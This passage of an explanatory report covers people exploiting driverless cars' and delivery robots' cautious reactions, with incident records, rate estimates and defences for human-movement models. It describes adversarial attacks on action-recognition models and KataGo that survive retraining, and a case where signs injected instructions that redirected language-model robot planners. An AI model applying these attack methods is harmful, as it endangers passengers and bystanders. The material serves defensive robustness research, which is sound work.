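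### Whose hand signals count?

A police officer can hold traffic at a green light or wave it through a red one, so a driverless car must also sometimes obey a person's gestures over the signals. According to a crash report filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles slowed at a green light in January 2026 for a uniformed officer directing traffic. The car was then in a collision involving an SUV, with no reported injuries.

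A driverless car that is too strict about whose gestures count will ignore real officers. Police officials told the Police Executive Research Forum, a US policing organisation, that driverless vehicles do not always respond appropriately when officers direct traffic. NHTSA has also complained that driverless vehicles have entered emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. But if the car is too lenient, any passer-by can direct it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what happens if the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer.

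The car could look for a uniform, so that an impostor would need a costume as well as the right gesture. But it can't ignore everyone without a uniform. Hogan notes that city workers also direct traffic, and that ordinary people wave one another through when the lights fail or a fallen tree blocks the road.

A car could reasonably stop for almost anyone who signals it to, but require strong evidence of authority, and a clear road, before obeying a signal to drive through a red light. Obeying a false signal to stop usually just delays the car, while obeying a false signal to go could send it into crossing traffic. A stranger could still hold the car in place with a raised hand, but they could already do that by standing in front of it.

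Waymo's recalls in late 2026 concerned real instructions, not false ones. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

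The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which draws on the company's filing, an officer signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The robotaxi read the gesture correctly but stopped following the instruction once crossing traffic happened to hide the officer. Someone who blocked the car's view on purpose might have caused the same lapse, though Waymo had finished updating its vehicles by 6 November. The update was reportedly meant to make the cars respond better to police and emergency personnel, but that does not settle Hogan's question about impostors.

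### The case for letting pedestrians win

Millard-Ball sees an opportunity in pedestrians' advantage over driverless cars. If the cars are slow in busy centres, people may walk or cycle instead, and planners could reserve those streets for walking and cycling and have cars drop passengers at the edges. Planners who want to keep cars moving could put up fences, remove crossings and punish jaywalking more harshly. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a third outcome from his work, in which people go back to driving themselves because human drivers can still make pedestrians give way.

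Much of what looks like exploitation may also be people using a right that human drivers deny them. Madigan and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which drivers gave way at zebra crossings only 5% of the time when a pedestrian was present. Someone who steps onto a zebra crossing because a driverless car will stop is technically making a motion attack, but the car should stop for them anyway.

Passengers may like this less than pedestrians do. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball comparing the ride to one down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Delays can add up even if nobody is malicious. If people step out at random at a rate $\lambda$ and each takes a time $d$ to cross, the road is clear for a fraction $e^{-\lambda d}$ of the time. With eight-second crossings, that is 51% at five crossings a minute but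 only 7% at twenty. This might be good on a shopping street but would be a serious problem on a road that ambulances use.

The argument for yielding is much weaker when someone stays in front of a car to trap its passenger, because the rule exists to let people cross safely and this person isn't crossing. For the first few seconds, though, the car may be unable to distinguish this person from someone who is crossing.

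## What have people done to robots and driverless cars in public?

People have stood in front of driverless cars to harass the passengers, blocked delivery robots as a protest, and boxed in robotaxis with traffic cones. They have also slashed tyres, smashed windscreens and kicked robots over, none of which depends on how the machine reacts. None of the cases below involved fooling a model with a subtle movement. The people who exploited a reaction relied on the machine stopping when someone or something was in its way.

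### Passengers who couldn't leave

In January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding home through San Francisco in a Waymo with two other passengers when a man crossed the street in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at them. Griffith reported in The New York Times that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car did not move while he was near it.

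The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo said it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. Riders can't take over the driving, and getting out to run seemed unsafe because the man was trying to open the doors. After about six minutes, bystanders who were cheering the man on distracted him, and the car drove off when he moved away from it. The police arrived soon after, and their report supported Fulop's account.

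The way it ended suggests that the man's position kept the car from moving and that his punches made no difference. It is less clear whether he meant to stop it. Fulop thought he was overcome with anger at the car, and anyone who walks up to a Waymo to hit it will keep it from moving, whether or not they have thought about how it reacts. The passengers were stuck either way, but if he hadn't thought about the car's reaction, this wasn't strictly a motion attack.

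The intent is clearer in a 2024 case from San Francisco, where a man stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo at a red light, left, and came back with a second man. KQED, a local broadcaster, reports that they demanded her phone number while she repeatedly asked them to move. This went on for a few minutes, and the car remained stalled even after the men moved.

In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson and forced it to stop. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, but gave up after about five minutes, according to Griffith. Sorman-Nilsson seems to have believed they were trying to rob him. If they were, this case comes closest of these to exploiting a machine's reaction for material gain.

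Holding a car in place can also make it easier to attack. *Incident 1599* in the AI Incident Database describes a man in San Francisco grabbing the bumper of a Waymo on 9 May 2026, after which the car reportedly stayed put. He and another man smashed its windows and climbed on it while a passenger, Sherman Watson, was inside. Remote support declined Watson's request to move the car. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared for his life. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, says the attack lasted about ten minutes and the police classed it only as "malicious mischief".

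Griffith writes that a taxi driver would have driven away from Fulop's attacker. Many drivers probably would have, though they might have injured the man, who was holding the bumper. Some passengers prefer driverless cars. Sorman-Nilsson felt safe behind locked doors with cameras recording the men, and thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Green still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing. Fulop, however, stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy on hostile people.

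Some threats to passengers in stationary driverless cars don't exploit the car's cautious driving. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a man who waved a knife beside a robotaxi. The car had stopped for a traffic light, as a taxi with a driver would have done.

### Blocking a robot as a protest

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, has carried out the clearest motion attack among the public cases. She has spent months standing in front of the Uber Eats delivery robots that arrived in Philadelphia in March 2026, using only her body to try to make them stop. She told Hunt (2026), in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, that she is protesting against companies that replace human delivery workers.

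She typically delays a robot for 10 or 15 minutes, "moving as it does", according to HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*, a summary of her CNN interview. She does with her body what the thieves in Colledanchise's hypothetical kidnap do with boxes. The robot is behaving correctly when it gives way to her. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* explains that Pennsylvania law requires these machines to yield to pedestrians.

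On 14 October, police officers told Marvin several times to step aside. She refused, and they arrested her and cited her for disorderly conduct. They had come to investigate "criminal mischief involving a robot", but the citation seems to rest on her refusal to obey them, so it doesn't settle whether blocking a robot is itself an offence. Marvin plans to keep blocking robots and to contest the charge as a violation of her right to protest. She estimates that, at worst, blocking a robot makes an office worker's lunch 15 minutes late.

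### Cones and eggs in Denver

Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* describes a man who stops his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, places traffic cones around the car and throws eggs at it. A Waymo investigator told the police about "approximately 30 recorded incidents" involving him.

The man in Denver exploits two of the Waymo's reactions. It stops for the Corolla, and *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that it treats the cones as marking a no-go zone. Someone who stops a car by standing in front of it has to stay there. With cones, the man can step back and throw eggs, which is ordinary vandalism, and he sometimes drives off and leaves the car boxed in.

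The police had not publicly identified the Denver man by early December, so his motive is unknown. The Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo for passengers. At least one attack happened with a passenger on board. Jeff Hunley, who filmed it, said he was more shocked than scared and doubted that the man had noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

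Waymo opened its Denver service to the public on 1 September 2026. Virgilio's *Altro che hacker* reports that a Waymo investigator took seven of the incidents to the police on 16 October. Deputy District Attorney Philip Reinert called the dispute a civil matter and declined to bring charges. A spokesman for his office said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed."

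The office later softened its position. Its spokesman said it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. On 3 December, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reported that officials were still investigating whether the man had committed a crime worth prosecuting. The article mentioned no charge.

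The cleaning bill matters because the prosecutors' first view depended on there being no damage, but reports of the bill conflict. Several put the total at about $2,000, which is $67 per incident if it covers all 30, or $286 if it covers only the seven that Waymo took to the police, as Virgilio reports. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, or $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 incidents. Jason Dunn, a former US Attorney for Colorado, thinks the costs would probably support a charge of criminal mischief, according to HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, which summarises another outlet's report.

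In 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel targeted San Francisco's robotaxis, and protesters there found that putting a traffic cone on a car's bonnet would disable it. Cuthbertson writes that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard, while Tangermann writes that cones obstruct the cameras. If Cuthbertson is right, the protesters made the software detect construction that wasn't there, but they did it with a cone rather than with their own movements.

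In 2024, someone in San Francisco blocked the sensors of a Waymo carrying two passengers, who reported feeling trapped, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 853*.

### Vandalism, theft and collisions

Prosecutors have brought charges when the damage was obvious. SF District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced four counts of vandalism against a 45-year-old man. Silicon Valley Daily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists what he allegedly did:

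- On 4 July 2025, he dived onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors.
- On 29 July, he damaged the tyres and mirror of one car, and the top sensor and a wiper of another within half an hour.
- On 11 August, he stamped on a windscreen until it caved in, with a passenger inside the car.

Only the use of the cone could count as exploiting a car's reaction. The announcement doesn't explain why the car with the passenger was stationary, so his presence may or may not have kept it there. An earlier San Francisco case involved only force. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing 17 Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco's Tenderloin* (2024) reports that prosecutors accused a man of damaging cars on 17 occasions in three days. He pleaded not guilty.

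People also attack delivery robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* describes a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento who filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", got nearly 2.5 million views. Such attention is a kind of reward, and might tempt people who have no grievance against robots. When the psychologist Lindsay Ouellette surveyed college students, one in five said they would consider aggression towards a delivery robot for $100.

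Thieves have robbed delivery robots too, but by force. Interesting Engineering's *Food delivery robots are being robbed in the US*, from 2023, describes people prising open the compartments to take the food. This is easier than herding a robot into an alley to rob it, which may be why robbery by herding remains hypothetical.

Staging collisions with driverless cars for insurance money doesn't seem to have become a business. Ethos Risk Services, a firm that investigates insurance claims, says in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Be Used to Stage Accidents?* that large-scale fraud involving autonomous vehicles "has not appeared yet". The statement is more credible because the firm would benefit if insurers worried more about such fraud, but it doesn't rule out small schemes. The nearest case is a civil suit in which Waymo accuses a Tesla driver of rear-ending one of its cars on purpose. Waymo wants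 $45,795 in compensation and $137,000 in punitive damages from him, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*. Even if the allegation is true, he hit the Waymo himself, whereas a fraudster would want the robotaxi to look responsible.

All of these cases involve machines on wheels, so they can't show whether anyone has provoked a humanoid robot in public into hitting or pushing somebody.

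### The cases compared

In the table, "position" means that people used their bodies, or the bikes they were riding, to get in the way.

| Case | Means | Reaction exploited | What the person gained | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, January 2026: man stays beside a Waymo | Position, with punches | Car stays put near a person | Nothing material; an outlet for anger | Three passengers |
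| San Francisco, 2024: two men stand in front of a Waymo | Position | Same | A chance to harass the passenger | The passenger and traffic behind |
| Los Angeles: five men on e-bikes surround a Waymo | Position | Same | Nothing; possibly attempted robbery | The passenger |
| San Francisco, May 2026: man grabs the bumper | Position, then force | Same | Time to smash the car | The passenger and Waymo |
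| Philadelphia, 2026: professor blocks delivery robots | Position | Robot gives way to pedestrians | Publicity for a protest | Uber Eats and waiting customers |
| Denver, 2026: man boxes in about 30 Waymos | Objects, with eggs | Car stops for vehicles and cones | Unknown | Waymo and at least one passenger |
| San Francisco, 2023: activists put cones on bonnets | Objects | Car treats the cone as a hazard, or loses its view | Publicity for a protest | Operators and other road users |
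| San Francisco, 2024: someone blocks a Waymo's sensors | Obstruction of sensors | Car stays put without a clear view | Unknown | Two passengers |
| San Francisco, 2025: alleged damage to four Waymos | Force, and one cone | None, except perhaps with the cone | Unknown | Waymo and one passenger |
| Various US cities: people kick, tip or rob delivery robots | Force | None | Food, amusement or online attention | Operators, restaurants and customers |

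People have achieved two of the possible gains from motion attacks, halting a service and reaching a passenger. Halting a service doesn't require going near a car. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026) describes how a prankster did it by getting 50 of the cars ordered to the same street.

### How common are these attacks?

These attacks are rare per trip, but nobody outside the companies can say how rare. Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence". Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, so even one such attack per 100,000 trips would mean 150 a year.

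The rate can also be calculated per mile. Stumpf puts Waymo's total at more than 270 million driverless miles, growing by about 4 million a week. The table has four cases in which people positioned themselves to keep a Waymo with passengers inside from moving, or about one per 68 million miles. This is a lower limit, because it counts only cases that the press reported and the table includes. If the true number were 100 times higher, there would be about six a week at the current mileage. That might still be acceptable for a service of this size, but the cases would be hard to dismiss as isolated events.

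Averages also don't show how many incidents one person can cause. The man in Denver accounts for about 30 in under three months, against a fleet of just over 100 cars.

The available rates for delivery robots measure different things. Spider's Web's *Roboty z jedzeniem ofiarami agresji. Wandali nie obchodzi, że czekasz na kebsa* (2026) reports that about 2% of Kiwibot's deliveries in early tests at Berkeley ended in incidents, including tipped and damaged robots. Serve Robotics claimed in 2023 that it completed 99.9% of deliveries, which would mean that at most one in 1,000 failed for any reason. But Serve's figure would count a delivery as completed even if someone had delayed the robot for 15 minutes.

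Incident counts are incomplete. Police in Philadelphia say they hear about attacks on robots only if somebody reports them, and Serve's chief executive calls it "very rare" for his company to contact the police. Waymo reported seven of its 30 or so Denver incidents to the police, so a count based on those reports would miss about three-quarters of them. The police category "malicious mischief" is also too broad to separate a scratched door from the attack on Watson.

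Operators have the best records, but they don't have to share them. Waymo refused to give Watson the footage of his own attack, and Barmann reports that the police can't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wants to press charges. Federal data on automated vehicles can't replace these records. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, considers the data too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Even good crash data would leave out most of these cases because they involved no crash.

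Journalists tend to cover incidents that somebody filmed, and probably miss most of the milder ones. SFist, a San Francisco news site, assumes that all its readers have seen or heard of an angry or drunk person getting in a Waymo's way. That is only an impression, but it suggests that such behaviour is much more familiar in the city than the few detailed reports would imply.

Subtle attacks would be the easiest to miss. If someone changed pace beside a robot and made it swerve, the operator would probably blame a software fault, and the attacker would have no reason to correct them. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried this, though it is better evidence that people who want to stop a machine have not needed subtle methods.

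## Can the models that read human movement be made robust?

Developers can make these models much harder to fool, but tests on programs that play Go suggest that an attacker who knows the defence and keeps searching will often find another way to fool them. The defences below also address only cases where a model misreads what someone is doing. They would not have helped the passengers trapped by people standing in front of Waymos, because those cars had correctly detected someone in the way.

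### Training a model on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. They look for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $x$ is a movement, $y$ is its correct label, $f_\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner maximisation finds the alteration $\delta$, within the perturbation limit $\epsilon$, that does the most damage. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage.

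No model can resist arbitrarily large changes to a movement and stay accurate. Diao and colleagues cite a result that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier can resist every change up to $r$ without losing accuracy. Beyond that distance, an altered push may be identical to a real punch, and no training can make a model classify both correctly.

Diao and colleagues trained and attacked several networks that recognise actions from skeletons. The table gives the accuracy of two of them, MS-G3D and SGN, on unaltered movements and under a 200-step white-box attack called SMART. MART and TRADES are forms of adversarial training developed for images, and MMAT is the researchers' own method.

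| Training | MS-G3D, unaltered | MS-G3D, attacked | SGN, unaltered | SGN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 1.5% | 94.1% | 22.6% |
| MART | 90.6% | 81.8% | 92.1% | 31.3% |
| TRADES | 90.0% | 84.3% | 91.2% | 36.5% |
| MMAT | 93.8% | 84.8% | 93.9% | 48.4% |

TRADES makes MS-G3D far more robust, but it also raises the error rate on ordinary movements from 5.6% to 10%. If every error matters equally, TRADES is worth using only when more than about 5% of encounters are attacks. For MMAT, which lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, the threshold is about 0.7%. A robot that meets hardly any attackers could therefore do more harm with the defence than without it, unless the errors an attacker causes are much worse than ordinary ones.

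MMAT sacrifices less ordinary accuracy because it trains on a mixture of unaltered movements, natural-looking attacks that respect bone lengths and joint limits, and attacks that don't respect them. For two of three networks, the natural-looking attacks mainly improved ordinary accuracy, while the others mainly improved robustness. Diao and colleagues suspect that the natural-looking attacks work like extra real data. On a third network, ST-GCN, MMAT raised ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 91.0%.

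They also tried an attack designed to get round defences that only hide the model's gradients. It lowered accuracy by just another 0.9 points on MS-G3D and 2 points on SGN, which is encouraging. But the dataset contains 2,337 recordings of only five people, and the researchers split it at random, so the networks were almost certainly tested on people they had trained on. SGN also misread more than half of the attacked movements even with the defence.

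Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Bones of Contention*, present attacks that need fewer queries, then propose four adaptive defences. *QCLR* (2026) proposes an add-on module that uses quantisation, which means rounding values to a limited set. Rounding can remove a change smaller than the gap between two permitted values, but probably not a visible sway.

### A humanoid that keeps its balance

Adversarial training can also help a robot stay on its feet. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going*, trained the controller of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, against a second network that tries to make it fall. This network adds errors of limited size to the robot's sensor readings and motor commands, and maximises

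$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \hat R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]-\lambda\sum_t b_t.$$

Here $\hat R$ is high when the robot falls or becomes unstable, and $b_t$ is 1 whenever the network interferes and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\lambda$ limits the network's interference to vulnerable moments, such as the step from flat ground onto stairs. When the researchers let the network interfere all the time, the controller became too cautious and did worse in undisturbed conditions.

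The usual alternative is to add random errors during training. In simulation, a controller trained that way succeeded 94.4% of the time with random errors but 0% of the time with errors chosen by the network, although both kinds came from the same range. The controller trained against the network succeeded 97.4% of the time with random errors and 95.7% with chosen ones. As before, a low average risk did not mean a low worst-case risk, in this case for a robot's balance. A new network trained from scratch against the finished controller might still make it fail more than 4.3% of the time.

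The study reports 40% better terrain traversal and 32% lower tracking error, which is how far the robot strays from the movement it should follow. The 40% appears to be a relative gain. In an earlier version, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), the real robot's average success on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass rose from 64% to 90%, with 20 tries on each. That is a rise of 26 percentage points, which is about 40% of the original 64%. The new controller also finished a 48-second dance, while the one trained on random errors lost its balance after 26 seconds.

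These tests measured robustness to disturbances, and none of them involved a person trying to make the robot fail. The robot might cope better with a shove than it did before, but nobody tested that. The controller also doesn't determine whom the robot greets or fights, so better balance won't stop a robot guard from misreading an intruder and shaking his hand.

### Does retraining close a weakness or move it?

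Go programs are a good test of robustness because researchers kept attacking them after each repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences against the ring trick that had beaten KataGo. The new attackers had the same access to the program as the original attacker.

KataGo's developer first defended the program by retraining it. From December 2022, a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, began from positions based on the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then gave that attacker more training against the retrained program, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The attacker needed only 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and it won with a slight variation on the same ring. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones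 for no reason. The developer added examples from the newer attacks, but the next version lost to a larger ring.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the program trained against the latest attacker, then a new attacker trained against the program. The program learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time. It still often lost to the attacker from the last round and to one that had taken no part in the rounds.

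The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its assessment from small areas of the board, which seemed a plausible reason for missing a large ring. The researchers trained a professional-level program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but an attacker beat that too.

The results depend on how many positions the program examines before each move. The 27% in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account published on the website of FAR.AI, the research institute that led the work.

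| Defended program | Attacker | Positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
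| After nine rounds | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining mostly replaced the weakness with a similar one. Nearly all the reliable new attacks used rings of another shape or size, which a human player would recognise as the same trick and could easily learn to stop. The programs seem to have learned to handle the particular rings they met without learning a general concept of a ring. A robot retrained on one published trigger could likewise remain vulnerable to a slightly different lean or a slower version of the same step.

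Retraining did increase the computing needed for an attack. The fresh attacker needed about 500 days on one graphics processor before it won 60% of games against the nine-round program at 256 positions per move. A thief is unlikely to use that much computing, but others can copy a trick once one person has found and published it, and a human expert reproduced several of the attacks by hand.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. They therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might one day make a Go program fully robust. Collecting attacks on a robot would be slower if people had to perform each one.

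*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later defence that also changes the network, alternating convolutional and transformer layers. This cuts the measured chance of a successful ring attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. The measurement uses 24 games from the original attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the new network would resist an attacker who had practised on it.

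### What a smoothing certificate covers

Randomised smoothing can provide something that retraining can't, which is a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise to every coordinate of a movement, has the model label many noisy copies, and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and that label wins a share $p$ of the votes, no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

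can alter the outcome. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all coordinates. Because the developer estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty. It promises only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be certified too.

The guarantee is very small for the movements people actually make. Noise of 5 centimetres and a 99% vote give $R\approx 11.6$ centimetres. Two seconds of Koren and colleagues' data contain 450 depth values, from 15 joints over 30 frames. If the whole body sways by $d$ throughout, the size of the change is $d\sqrt{450}\approx 21d$, so the guarantee covers a sway of about half a centimetre. Covering 29 centimetres, the larger estimate of what Koren and colleagues' attack needed against one model, would require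 noise of about 2.6 metres, which would make the skeleton unrecognisable.

Smoothing may still help outside its guarantee, but Diao and colleagues' tests show that a weak attack can make it look more effective than it is. With smoothing, ST-GCN got 64.6% of attacked movements right when the attack ran for 50 steps, but 14.3% when it ran for 200. Under the longer attack, accuracy fell below 40% on three of the four networks they tested with smoothing.

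These certificates are also designed for models that output labels. A model that outputs a skeleton, such as Koren and colleagues', would need a different guarantee about how far the predicted limbs could move.

### Checking whether a movement is possible

A simple check could reject skeletons whose bones change length, whose joints bend too far, or whose limbs accelerate faster than muscles allow, and it should catch many computed attacks. For example, an attack might shift one end of a 30-centimetre forearm, held across the camera's view, towards the camera and the other end away from it. If each end moves 12 centimetres, the forearm appears to be 38 centimetres long. If each end moves only 4 centimetres, it appears to be 31, and an error at the upper end of the first Kinect's usual range could have the same effect. A check strict enough to catch the smaller change would raise constant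 false alarms.

The check works well alongside adversarial training. Before MMAT, an attack that ignored anatomy could fool ST-GCN while changing bone lengths by an average of 0.7%, but afterwards it had to change them by 48%, which any check would detect. But an attacker who knows about the check can keep the movements anatomically plausible from the start. The attacks by Cao, Ye and colleagues already keep bone lengths and the flow of movement within limits.

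The main weakness of a plausibility check is that any movement a live person makes is physically possible, so the check protects a service that receives skeleton data over the internet better than it protects a robot in a lobby. Similarly, a forecasting model could discard a recorded path that no car can drive, but AdvDO already based its paths on how vehicles steer and accelerate.

Whoever sets the limits would also need data from people who use wheelchairs or prostheses, or who have tremors. Otherwise the check may treat them as attackers.

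### Asking a second sensor or a second model

Comparing several sensors can expose a forged signal, because a person who appears to the camera but not to the laser scanner is probably not there. The comparison can't expose an intruder who really sways, because every working sensor will record the sway. A second viewpoint still helps when the attack depends on an angle, for instance when one walker hides another from the camera. Combining sensors also introduces fragility, which Li and colleagues list among the field's overlooked problems.

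Using different kinds of information helps more. In the outdoor tracker tests, people had less success against BoT-SORT, which also compares appearance, when the two walkers wore different colours. But an attacker who knows this can dress like the person they want to be mistaken for.

The agent could also act only if two models predict the same reaction. Koren and colleagues' transfer results suggest that adding the TCN as a check on DeepGRU would have stopped most of the altered movements made for DeepGRU, but adding DeepGRU as a check on the TCN would have stopped fewer than a fifth of those made for the TCN. An attacker who knew about both models could search for a movement that fools both.

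This defence also inconveniences ordinary users. If each model misreads 5% of innocent movements, the two may disagree in up to 10% of encounters. Whenever they disagree, the agent needs something harmless to do.

### Waiting before an irreversible response

A guard can step back at once and decide later whether to hit anyone. Let $c_w$ be the cost of hitting an innocent person and $c_m$ the extra cost of failing to hit a real attacker. The guard should hit only if the probability of a real attack exceeds

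$$\frac{c_w}{c_w+c_m}.$$

If the first harm is 100 times the second, the threshold is 99%. A single glance will rarely justify that much confidence, so the guard should keep watching.

Waiting before acting on a forecast makes a subtle attack harder because the attacker has to keep the model wrong for longer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' attacks on forecasts of city traffic succeeded less than half as often when they had to distort every forecast for three seconds instead of a single forecast. The researchers didn't propose this as a defence, but a car that acted only on persistent forecasts would be harder to attack for the same reason.

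Extra time won't help if the model is confidently wrong. KataGo, for instance, often estimated a high chance of winning until just before it lost the ring of stones. Repeated observations of the same misleading posture may also add almost no new information, so an agent that treats 30 similar frames as 30 independent pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

An agent has to make some decisions immediately. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second, so it should brake for a possible pedestrian first and reconsider afterwards. Hesitating also helps an attacker who wants the agent to stand still.

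### What a fair test would include

A fair test needs an attacker who knows the defence. In the Go experiments, the repaired KataGo looked perfect until the attacker had practised against it. Testers should therefore let the attacker train against the finished defence, and report how much computing power and how many attempts a successful attack took. Tseng and colleagues also ask whether a program makes losing mistakes that a human wouldn't. Testers could sensibly ask the same about a robot that punches someone for leaning.

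The tester should have people perform the attacks with their own movements. Some of them should practise with feedback from the model and try to work out why any computed trigger works. The tester should also run the same trials with unaltered movements to see how often the wrong response happens anyway, and record how well the defended model serves ordinary users.

The test should also end with a physical robot. Errors can be lost between the camera and the motors, and a robot that turns or steps forward changes what its camera records. The tester should count the robot's actions rather than the model's labels. For safety, the robot could act out a punch at low force against a padded target.

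The studies of defences in this section each meet only part of this:

| Study | Attacker trained against the defence | People performed the attack | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues, skeleton recognition | Computed attacks on the defended model | No | No |
| Tseng and colleagues, Go | Yes, after the defence was finished | Yes, by choosing moves | No |
| Zhang, Cao and colleagues, humanoid | Yes, during training in simulation | No | Yes, but with no attacker present |

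Testers also need many trials to show that a movement rarely works. If people try it 20 times without success, the tester can be 95% confident only that it works less than about 14% of the time. Lowering that 14% bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

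## Do safety filters and protective stops keep an attacker from causing harm?

Safety filters and protective stops can keep a robot from injuring people even when its model misclassifies what they are doing, because these defences respond to distance, speed and force instead of the meaning of a movement. They do little against an attacker who wants the robot to stand still, because many of them work by stopping it. They can also fail when someone moves faster than the designers assumed, or when the robot reaches a state with no safe action.

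### Leaving dangerous actions out

A robot that greets visitors at an exhibition does not need to punch. If its designers give it a fixed list of actions that leaves out punching, an attacker's movements cannot provoke a punch. Koren and colleagues' models have no such list because they output joint positions directly. Designers of a greeting robot that used one of these models could not block the forward reach that begins a punch without also blocking handshakes. They would have to limit the arm's speed and force, which are the main differences between the two actions.

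Removing the guard's ability to punch doesn't help against the hypothetical intruder, who wants the guard to shake hands instead. It would even let every intruder avoid being punched, which this one had to do by manipulating the guard.

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, make a similar point about robots that take their plans from language models. A delivery robot that reads a malicious sign and carries a package to the wrong room may never collide with anything, so a physical safety check would let it go ahead. Their defence also compares every action with a digitally signed mission, which lists the actions, objects and places the user has authorised. In 240 trials, injected instructions led the planning models away from the mission 109 times, and the check rejected the action each time.

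These results are preliminary, and the attacks used language, but the same idea could protect a door. If the guard can open it only for someone with a valid badge, an intruder might trick the guard into a handshake but not into opening the door. The check can only refuse actions, so it can't get a stopped robot moving again.

### Limiting force and speed

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes two methods for robots that share a workspace with people. Power and force limiting allows a moving robot to touch someone but limits how hard. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people that it can stop before touching them.

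The first method turns a force limit into a speed limit. Suppose the robot hits a part of the body that behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, and all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it. The force stays below $F_{\max}$ if the speed of the impact stays below

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu=\frac{m_r m_h}{m_r+m_h},$$

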